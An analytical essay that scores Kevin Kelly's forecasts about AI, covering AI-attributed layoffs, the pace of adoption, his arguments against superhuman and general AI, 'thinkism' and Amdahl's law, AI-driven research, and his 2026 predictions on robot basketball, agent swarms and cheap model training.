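In his November 2024 memo, Kelly estimated that "just several hundred employees" out of billions had lost their jobs to AI, most of them translators and a few of them help desk workers. The estimate was almost certainly too low even then, because employers had already blamed AI for thousands of announced job cuts. Kelly republished the memo in August 2025 and said he thought it still held up.

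The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is much larger now. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is still only about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical month.

Announced layoffs are weak evidence of how AI has affected jobs. Goldman's count misses jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, because it includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI. The count may also be too high, because a company that is losing customers, or that hired too many people in a boom, would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, not because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said that the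 money for those roles was being replaced even if the jobs weren't.

Challenger's monthly figures are a good reason to doubt employers who blame AI for job cuts. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but 1,265 in October. That 97 percent drop in five months would be much better explained by a few large announcements, or by a change in which excuse sounds best, than by a change in AI's ability to replace people.

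To show that AI caused job losses, you would need to compare workers whose tasks AI can do with similar workers whose tasks it can't, before and after companies adopted it. Goldman has some evidence of this kind. Industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and the bank sees losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. It used a model to estimate the overall effect at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. But those industries may also have been shrinking for other reasons, and Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, points out that there is still little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive.

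Data for the whole economy still support Kelly's claim that there is no mass displacement. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0 percent. Some informed people disagreed with Kelly, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

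Low unemployment can hide a problem for people looking for their first job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that AI's effects so far have appeared in weak hiring, not layoffs. Goldman expects larger job losses after 2027. Its economists found that most of the harm automation does to workers comes in recessions, and there hasn't been one since AI became good at office work.

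### How long adoption will take

Kelly also claimed in the memo that even if AI stopped improving that day, it would take "5 to 10 years" to fully absorb existing AI. He again drew on the history of electricity. Companies couldn't get much out of electric motors and telephones until they had changed their buildings and management, and he thought AI would require a similar redesign. The forecast is open until late 2029 at the earliest, and it is hard to test because AI has kept improving.

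So far, the pace of adoption in business fits Kelly's view. The Census Bureau's survey found that 25 percent of American workplaces were using AI in late 2026, including those that used it only a little. But Kelly seems to have been wrong that small companies adopted AI first because they could change more easily. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

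AI's capabilities have changed much faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are easier to hand over than whole jobs because they come with clear instructions and a finished product to deliver. Someone also still has to find and fix the work that isn't good enough.

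The gap between this score and the unemployment rate fits Kelly's theory of slow adoption. But his reassurance that "we have time" depended partly on his view that AI itself was improving slowly. Companies that take until 2034 to adopt the AI of 2024 will be competing with companies that started later with far better AI.

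## Forecasts about the limits and pace of AI

Kelly told companies they had time to adapt, partly because he thought AI was improving slowly and would probably never surpass people in general. Many experts disagreed. When he made his full case in 2017, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were all worried about superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses people across nearly all kinds of thinking. A panel of nine experts had recently agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far away.

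### From "very possible" to a myth

Kelly had been less skeptical in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). There he argued against the idea of the Singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving AI makes technical progress too fast for people to foresee. But he saw nothing in the universe or in our minds that would prevent a machine from being as smart as us, and probably smarter. He thought it "very possible" that such a machine would appear by 2045 or long before, and he bet that Google would make it.

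Kelly denied that a smarter-than-human AI would change much at once. He imagined one being recognized on February 12, 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in the Singularity, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

"Very possible" is too vague to score. The bet on Google is undecided but looks reasonable, because Google is one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

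Nine years later, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on The Technium, Kelly listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answered each with a counterclaim.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
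| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can reproduce human thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The last counterclaim repeats the thinkism argument from 2008, partly in the same words. The first is new, and it doesn't fit with the earlier post, in which Kelly bet on Google to build a "smarter-than-us intelligence". That bet makes no sense if "smarter than humans" means nothing.

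Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions starts with animals. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in 2017 that having many dimensions doesn't stop machines from surpassing people. This seems right. A decathlete who beats you in all ten events is a better athlete, however you weight the events. The comparison is unclear only when each side is better on some dimensions. Kelly himself assumed that one entity could be better on all of them when he predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better", because the forecast makes sense only if an entity could.

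Kelly's counterclaim about silicon may be true without supporting his case. In theory, any computer can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so Kelly concluded that only something very like brain tissue could think like a person at a useful speed. But a machine could surpass people without thinking like them. Kelly's own example is flight. Engineers gave up on flapping wings and used fixed wings and propellers instead, and airplanes now fly much faster than birds.

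Kelly asked why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum possible. In chess, at least, it wasn't, since computers had by then been beating world champions for twenty years.

Kelly ended the essay by admitting he could be wrong. He put the chance of a Singularity at "greater than zero" but thought it highly unlikely, and compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth preparing for but shouldn't govern everything else. He gave no specific probability, so the forecast can't be scored.

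He has since become less sure. In "Without a theory of intelligence", posted on The Technium in August 2026, he wrote that we don't know whether intelligence is one thing or several, "one dimension or many". His first counterclaim depended on knowing the answer. A month earlier, he had recommended a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and his "correct prediction" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028, according to RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated feed of his blog. It was too early to call that forecast correct, and Kelly had previously argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

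Kelly's view of the Singularity itself has changed less. In 2008 he expected people to realize one day that it had already happened. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports him saying that a singularity is visible only in retrospect, and that language was one. If so, nobody could show at the time that he was wrong.

### How fast AI has improved

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, however you measured it. AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, he said, "or even every 10 years". In his 2024 memo, *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, he wrote that "the only exponential in AI is in its input", meaning that developers needed exponentially more data and computing for a modest improvement in reasoning.

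Good evidence supported part of this. Developers measure a language model's progress partly by its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing (2²⁰).

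But a small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from a few seconds to about an hour. At that rate, it grows about 35-fold in three years. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

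The claim that only the inputs were exponential was wrong, because a longer time horizon is an output. It isn't the same as more intelligence, though, and software is easier to test than most work. The 2017 claim is harder to judge because METR's data start in 2019 and nobody knows what "twice as smart" would mean.

Kelly can't really use that second point in his defense. He has said repeatedly that no metric for intelligence exists, and without one he couldn't know that intelligence was growing slowly either. The memo even gives the lack of good measurements as one reason why the increase "has been very slow", but being unable to measure an increase doesn't make it slow.

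Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Kelly compared the usual picture of intelligence to a sound level in decibels. If a sound's power grows tenfold every year, its decibel level rises by a steady ten a year. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential AI, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so exponential progress in those adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But steady progress can reach human ability quickly if few levels are left, which is why Kurzweil said he was still comfortable with his date of 2029.

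It is too early to judge that date. Kurzweil has a poor record by Luu's scoring, but on this question events have moved much closer to his view than to Kelly's.

In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the computing needed for a given capability halves about every 8 months, and that its cost halves every 6 to 7 months once better chips are included. His own exponential figures are hard to reconcile with a memo in which only the inputs grew exponentially.

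Kelly was one of many forecasters who expected too little of AI, though he stated his view with unusual confidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

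### General and specialized AI

Kelly wrote in 2017 that "you can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions". He compared a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well.

Mathematics is a good test of this. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI. General models also do much of the world's programming. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's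 changes to the code. That score leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it was the highest in Anthropic's comparison.

Kelly's forecast was wrong as worded. He applied a rule about fixed resources to models whose resources were growing. If a model can't be made any larger, improving its French may well make it worse at chemistry. But developers kept making models larger and training them on more data, so the models could improve at both. Learning one skill can also improve others. For example, a model that learns to reason about code may get better at reasoning about other things.

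Specialized systems are still useful for some tasks, such as driving cars, which requires answers in a fraction of a second. Kelly's recent version of the argument is much easier to defend. In *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), he wrote that one AI might speed through a task on which another stalls, and that people will use whichever is cheaper, faster or smarter for the job. Even a general model that could do everything might be an expensive choice for simple tasks such as sorting mail.

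Kelly's prediction that no single entity will do everything better than humans do has held so far. No AI can do all the physical tasks an ordinary person does. In August 2026 he wrote on The Technium that AIs with robot bodies still "flail, flounder, and stall" because they have learned from words and not from the physical world.

This weakness fits Kelly's view that AI has a different mix of strengths from ours. It gives less support to the idea of a permanent limit, because Kelly says many labs are working on the problem, and he expects video and smart-glasses cameras to supply much of the missing data.

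### What thinking can't do

The strongest part of Kelly's case is his argument against "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the body ages just by reading everything in print, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting the data requires experiments, and many of these take months or years because cells need time to grow. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, so they have to be checked against reality.

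Programmers use a formula called Amdahl's law that makes his point precise. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a project has to happen at its own pace, and that AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*. If a new drug takes ten years and five of them are trials that can't be hurried, even an infinitely fast thinker needs five years.

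In mathematics, *s* is close to zero. Kelly wrote that without experiments and prototypes an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results", but in mathematics a thought can be the result. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof required no physical experiments. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Mathematics shows that Kelly's general statement was too broad, though it doesn't refute what he said about his own examples, which were cancer, aging, fusion and particle physics.

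Protein folding is a more complicated case. In the 2008 post, Kelly quoted believers in the Singularity who expected a smarter-than-human AI to solve the folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours, order the proteins by e-mail and receive them two days later. He called this an example of thinkism.

In 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. A prediction takes minutes or hours, while laboratory work might take months or years. AlphaFold is far from a superhuman general intelligence, which means that much of the problem was easier than either side had assumed.

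DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. This supports Kelly's claim that you can't do without experimental data. It also exposes a gap in what he said about simulations, because sometimes you can leave out nearly everything about a process and still get the answer. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape almost directly from patterns in known proteins, without simulating the folding step by step.

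Human trials of a promising drug usually take years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. AI could help a great deal by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials are wasted. Researchers can also run many experiments at once, but they would still have to wait five years to learn what a drug does to a patient over that time.

Kelly predicted that there would be no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day "or year" after a smarter-than-human AI appears. This already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI is making major discoveries before anyone has agreed that it is smarter than us. For medicine, the question is still open. The prediction will probably hold there for the minute, hour and day, but extending it to a whole year is much riskier.

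### AI that improves AI

Kelly also applied his criticism of thinkism to the Singularity believers' expectation that a smart AI will design a smarter one, which will design a smarter one still. He argued in 2017 that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data and trial and error as well as thought. In May 2026 he wrote that "while we seem close", nobody had yet made an AI that could make itself smarter.

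Kelly's remark still seems right if it means an AI that improves itself without people. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI could speed up AI research a lot while people still supply some of the best ideas. AI research also has different delays from medical research, where scientists have to wait for cells to grow and can't buy faster-growing ones. An experiment on a small language model may take hours, and the main limit is the supply of chips, which companies can buy more of.

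### His forecasts of autumn 2026

Kelly made several new forecasts in September and October 2026, and all are still open. The best defined is a bet with the writer Craig Mod, which Kelly described in "Robot Basketball" on The Technium. Mod says that a robot team could win a full-length game against the world's best human players by 2040, and Kelly says that won't happen. Kelly writes that the winner has to buy the gelato. The robots can't be bigger than professional players, and the usual rules on substitutions and game length apply.

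He gives physical reasons for his doubts. A person uses perhaps 400 watts playing basketball, while a robot needs about 2,000 for hard exertion, and engineers have been improving motors for more than a century. Robots also break when they fall, and basketball players get knocked over. The hardest part may be combining running, jumping, dribbling and shooting in one body. The same argument about trade-offs failed for language models, but it is more convincing here because a robot player, unlike a language model, can't be made ten times bigger.

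Roberts and Portus, who work on robotics and sport at Queensland University of Technology, describe a robot that has already beaten an elite table tennis player by reacting faster and more consistently than any person could. Table tennis has no collisions, so it tests few of the abilities that Kelly doubts. Kelly and Mod should decide now whether Kelly wins their bet if the best professionals never agree to play.

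The forecast with the earliest deadline comes from a talk in China on September 22. Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026) quotes Kelly as saying that in the next five years 99 percent of AIs won't come into contact with people, and that AI agents will instead call on other agents, negotiate with them and trade with them. The headline softens this to "may not" deal with people directly. The forecast could come true simply because of how AIs are counted. If a person asks one agent to plan a vacation and it starts 99 others, 99 percent of those AIs never deal with the person.

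In October Kelly predicted that a model as capable as today's best could run on a device you own "within a few years", and that an individual could afford to train one from scratch in about a decade. The second forecast follows from his figures. If the cost of training halves every six and a half months, it falls by a factor of about 360,000 in ten years, so a $500 million training run would then cost about $1,400. Keeping up that rate for ten years would be difficult.

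"Swarm Intelligence", which Kelly posted on October 12, forecasts what AI will be like in fifty years. He expects it to be like air, made up of huge numbers of small AIs that people rarely notice and that no company or government controls. People would have one or two personal agents and otherwise notice AI only as smart cars, kitchens and offices. He also warns that such a swarm could suddenly collapse and would need something like an immune system against scams and hostile agents.

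Kelly calls this only a possible world, though a more likely one than a single huge AI, so most of the forecast will be hard to score even in 2076. The claim that no institution will control the swarm is the easiest to check. In 2014 he predicted that AI would be almost invisible, and he has now given that forecast another fifty years to come true. He has also dropped one of the limits he predicted for AI, without saying so. In 2017 he expected hundreds of new species of AI, "none that will be general purpose", but his swarm includes "general purpose everyday AIs running the back offices of corporations".
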